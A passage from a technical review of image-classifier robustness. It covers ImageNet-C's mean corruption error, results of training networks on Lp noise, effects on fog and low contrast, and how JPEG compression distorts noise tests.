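CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ E_AlexNet(c, s), summed over the severities s = 1, …, 5,

where E is the error rate. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. A ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet under brightness changes and 89% as many under frosted glass blur, and its mCE is 76.7%. This is not an error rate, although many later studies leave out the division and report a plain average of error rates under the same name.

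A second version, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105% on it, which means that corruption adds slightly more errors for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. ResNet-50's better mCE therefore comes from its better clean accuracy.

Random Lp noise is drawn from an exactly defined region, an Lp ball, so a tester can state the radius and calculate how large the noise is. However, noise from real cameras is rarely distributed uniformly over such a ball. The corruptions in ImageNet-C resemble conditions that cameras encounter, but their severities have no common unit, and the 15 types are a sample from an open-ended list.

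Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C because the benchmark is meant to measure robustness to unseen corruptions. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, but uniform noise affects networks in nearly the same way as Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length. A network trained on Lp noise has therefore already seen something close to ImageNet-C's noise types, so the other types are a better test of its robustness to unseen corruptions.

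### Training on Lp noise

In their 2023 grid study, Siedel and colleagues tested their networks on 19 corruption types (the main 15 and the four extra ones) and reported the average error with and without the four noise types. The difference between the two averages gives the error on the noise types alone. For DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the error rates in percent were:

| Training noise | Clean images | Lp noise grid | Four noise types | Other 15 types |
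|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 53.7 | 70.6 | 46.2 |
| L0, ε = 0.03 | 23.6 | 47.3 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| L0.5, ε = 150,000 | 26.4 | 33.8 | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| L2, ε = 2.5 | 29.0 | 35.1 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| L∞, ε = 0.04 | 28.9 | 37.4 | 50.1 | 47.0 |
| C2 mixture | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.2 | 41.8 |

The C2 mixture (L0, L2 and L∞ noise at many strengths) lowers the average over all 19 corruption types from 51.33% to 39.31%. Over the 15 types that aren't noise, the average falls only from 46.19% to 41.75%. About 70% of the total improvement comes from the four noise types.

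Training on L2 noise alone lowers error on the Lp grid by 19 points but does not lower it on the other 15 corruption types. The network becomes less sensitive to those types, which add 17 points to its clean error, compared with 23 points for the ordinary network. But its clean error is 6 points higher, which cancels the gain. C2 works better partly because it raises clean error by only 3 points.

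The benefit is much smaller on Tiny ImageNet. Averaged over three architectures, C2 lowers the error on the non-noise types by 0.7 points, compared with 4.8 points on the CIFAR datasets. Training on a single norm above zero raises this error on Tiny ImageNet by 0.5 points for L0.5, 0.8 for L2 and 2.2 for L∞. Even with the noise types included, single-norm training raises or lowers the average error on Tiny ImageNet by at most one point.

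Adding C2 to other augmentation methods gives mixed results. These are DenseNet's error rates on the 15 non-noise types:

| Augmentation | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with C2 | Tiny ImageNet, alone | Tiny ImageNet, with C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 42.7% | 39.3% | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| AugMix | 35.9% | 36.0% | 66.4% | 65.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 33.3% | 37.4% | 72.4% | 70.4% |

C2 helps Mixup on CIFAR-100 but makes TrivialAugment 4 points worse. More than half of that drop comes from higher error on clean images. TrivialAugment already trains on changes in contrast, brightness and shape, and the added noise may interfere with what the network learns from them.

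### Why fog and low contrast are different

Ford and colleagues found in 2019 that training against pixel changes can make some realistic damage much more harmful. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on 15 corruption types from CIFAR-10-C, three of them noise. For noise training, they drew the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise between zero and a fixed maximum. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities:

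| Training | All 15 types | Three noise types | Other 12 types | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 58.5 | 80.7 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Gaussian noise up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.9 |
| Gaussian noise up to 0.4 | 74.7 | 84.6 | 72.2 | 51.8 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training and the weaker noise training both raise the overall average by about 5 points. If the average excludes the noise types, adversarial training raises it by only 1 point and the weaker noise training lowers it by 1. Stronger noise training lowers even the overall average.

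The losses are largest for severe fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, the ordinary network reaches 85.7%, compared with 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with the weaker noise training.

Both methods help a great deal against some other types of corruption. Accuracy under frosted glass blur rises from 51% to about 80% with either method, and noise training raises accuracy on pixelated images from 74% to 89%. These corruptions disturb fine detail but leave large shapes visible. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also describes noise training as a way to build robustness against high-frequency corruptions, which vary sharply from one pixel to the next.

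A likely explanation for the losses is that noise training makes a network ignore faint differences between pixels, because noise obscures them. Fog and low contrast make all differences faint, including those that reveal the object. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation and left the more complicated relationship with non-noise corruptions to future work.

Noise tests also reveal little about such failures for a geometric reason. Halving an image's contrast moves every value halfway towards the image's average brightness. If the values of a CIFAR image have a standard deviation of 0.2, this change has a Euclidean length of 0.5 × 0.2 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, slightly more than the strongest L2 noise in the grid study. All of that change is in one direction, towards a flat grey picture. Random L2 noise of length 5 typically moves the image only 5/√3,072 ≈ 0.09 in that direction, so a network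 can handle the noise well and still fail when the contrast drops.

Adversarial training can improve robustness to everyday changes even when it doesn't stop attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a defence that attackers had already broken, on short sequences of slightly changing Tiny ImageNet pictures. The changes included blur and weather as well as noise, and ALP made predictions flip 41% less often.

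### How JPEG files spoiled a noise test

Ford and colleagues also found that compressing test images can change a network's accuracy. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the released files, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had saved as lightly compressed JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference compression makes, but the network labelled one noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards.

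The format also affected conclusions about training. These are accuracies averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | In memory, ordinary training | In memory, noise training | JPEG files, ordinary training | JPEG files, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 52.3% |

When corruptions are applied in memory, training on noise raises accuracy by 27 points on Gaussian noise and lowers it by 6 on fog. When the corrupted images are loaded from JPEG files, the gain shrinks to 4 points and the loss disappears. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because it is stored as uncompressed arrays.

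JPEG compression is especially disruptive for noise tests because it simplifies fine detail, which makes up most of independent pixel noise. After compression, the changes to neighbouring pixels are no longer independent, so the noise is no longer a uniform draw from an Lp ball.

Testers should therefore add Lp noise in memory, just before the image enters the network, and publish the code and random seed instead of noisy pictures. They should resize the image first, because averaging four pixels into one afterwards would halve the noise. If they have to store noisy images, they should keep the exact values, because even a lossless file with 256 brightness levels can alter weak noise. In the "imperceptible" L0.5 setting for CIFAR, half the values change by less than half a brightness step, and rounding would undo those changes.

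### Using less noise in training

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that noise training does better when only part of the training data is noisy. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, add noise to all training images in roughly one epoch (a pass through the training set) out of five and use clean images in the rest. They also shrink the training steps in the noisy epochs to 0.4 times their usual size in the clean ones. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, the error rates were:

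| Training | Clean images | The 12 non-noise types |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 25.7% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise in some epochs | 24.9% | 43.2% |
| Impulse noise in some epochs | 24.8% | 43.8% |
| Gaussian noise in every epoch | 43.4% | 51.9% |

Occasional noise lowers both error rates, while constant noise raises them. On the non-noise types, the gain from occasional noise is about 4 points, similar to that of C2 in the grid study but without the loss of clean accuracy. AugMix without added noise does much better on these types, with an error rate of 34.6%, and adding occasional noise lowers it to 33.9%.

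The method also mostly avoids the losses on fog and contrast. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, occasional Gaussian noise lowered the error from 70.7% to 67.3% under fog and from 81.8% to 79.3% under low contrast. Some combinations with other training methods did slightly worse on these two corruptions. The ImageNet results from Wiemann and colleagues are best compared only with each other, because their average ImageNet-C error for an ordinary ResNet-50 is 89%, far above the 61% that Ford and colleagues measured for Inception v3 on the released files. Wiemann and colleagues did not test random Lp noise, although their Gaussian noise is close to L2 noise and their impulse noise is close to L0 noise.

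Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, measured how much of the training set needs to be corrupted to improve robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the images corrupted, ten times at each level. When salt-and-pepper noise replaced a fifth of the pixels in the test images, a network trained only on clean images was about 25% accurate. Corrupting 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Training with Gaussian noise or blur also gave most of its benefit once about 10% of the images were corrupted.

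Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on clean images and on the type of damage in its own training set, so their results don't show whether training on pixel noise helps against blur or fog. They also did not draw noise from Lp balls, although their Gaussian noise is close to L2 noise and their salt-and-pepper noise is close to L0 noise.

### Lp noise as one ingredient among many

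*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) uses random Lp noise in training but not in testing. The method trains on a mixture of real photographs and generated images, and repaints some of them in the style of random paintings. The repainting replaces surface texture, which makes the network rely more on shape. The best CIFAR-10 network was also trained with TrivialAugment, random erasing (which blanks out part of an image) and patches of L0, L0.5, L1, L2 and L∞ noise. It was 97.0% accurate on clean images and 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, where the previous leading method, NoisyMix, reached 92.8%.

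The study shows what noise adds to random erasing alone, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Dataset | Standard corruption set | Set of dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +12.2 | +3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | +13.6 | +3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | +1.2 | +1.2 |

The second test set contains corruptions chosen to be more diverse and less like the standard ones. On the CIFAR datasets, training with noise helps about four times as much on the standard set as on the second. The team states that its training noise includes no noise type from the test sets, but L2 noise is nearly Gaussian and L0 noise is nearly impulse noise, so the training noise still closely resembles some of the test noise.

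Some of the 12-point gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes from types of damage other than noise. In the grid study, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 43% of images with pixel noise. Only three of the 15 damage types are noise, so removing all those errors would raise the average accuracy by less than 9 points.

Noise has less effect in the full method. Adding both random erasing and noise raises accuracy by 1.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100-C, but lowers it by 0.8 points on the Tiny ImageNet version of the benchmark.

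Improvements don't always carry over between sets of realistic corruptions either. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces less stable parts of a network with altered copies of parts whose outputs change little when the image is corrupted. This lowers the mCE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 72.4%. For a network trained with AugMix, it lowers the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1% but raises it from 74.8% to 75.4% on the ImageNet set of dissimilar corruptions. The ImageNet comparison includes no test on random Lp noise.

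### What an Lp noise score can replace

The grid study reports both kinds of score for the same networks, so we can check whether one predicts the other. Across the twelve CIFAR-100 DenseNets trained on a single norm, error on the Lp grid has a correlation of about 0.87 with error on the four realistic noise types. Its correlation with error on the other 15 corruption types is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few networks. Adding the ordinary network and the three trained on mixtures raises the second correlation to about 0.6, mainly because the networks trained on mixtures do well on both tests.

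Choosing a network by its Lp noise score can therefore lead to the wrong choice for other conditions. On CIFAR-100, adding C2 to TrivialAugment cuts the error on the Lp grid from 42.7% to 25.3% but raises the error on the non-noise types by 4 points. A good Lp score is not evidence that a network will be robust to fog, low contrast or motion blur, so anyone who expects those conditions has to test for them directly.

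However, an Lp score can substitute for a test on pixel noise from a sensor or a faulty connection if the type and strength of the noise match. L2 noise represents Gaussian sensor noise, and L0 noise represents bit errors. Lp noise matches shot and speckle noise less closely, because their strength depends on each pixel's brightness.
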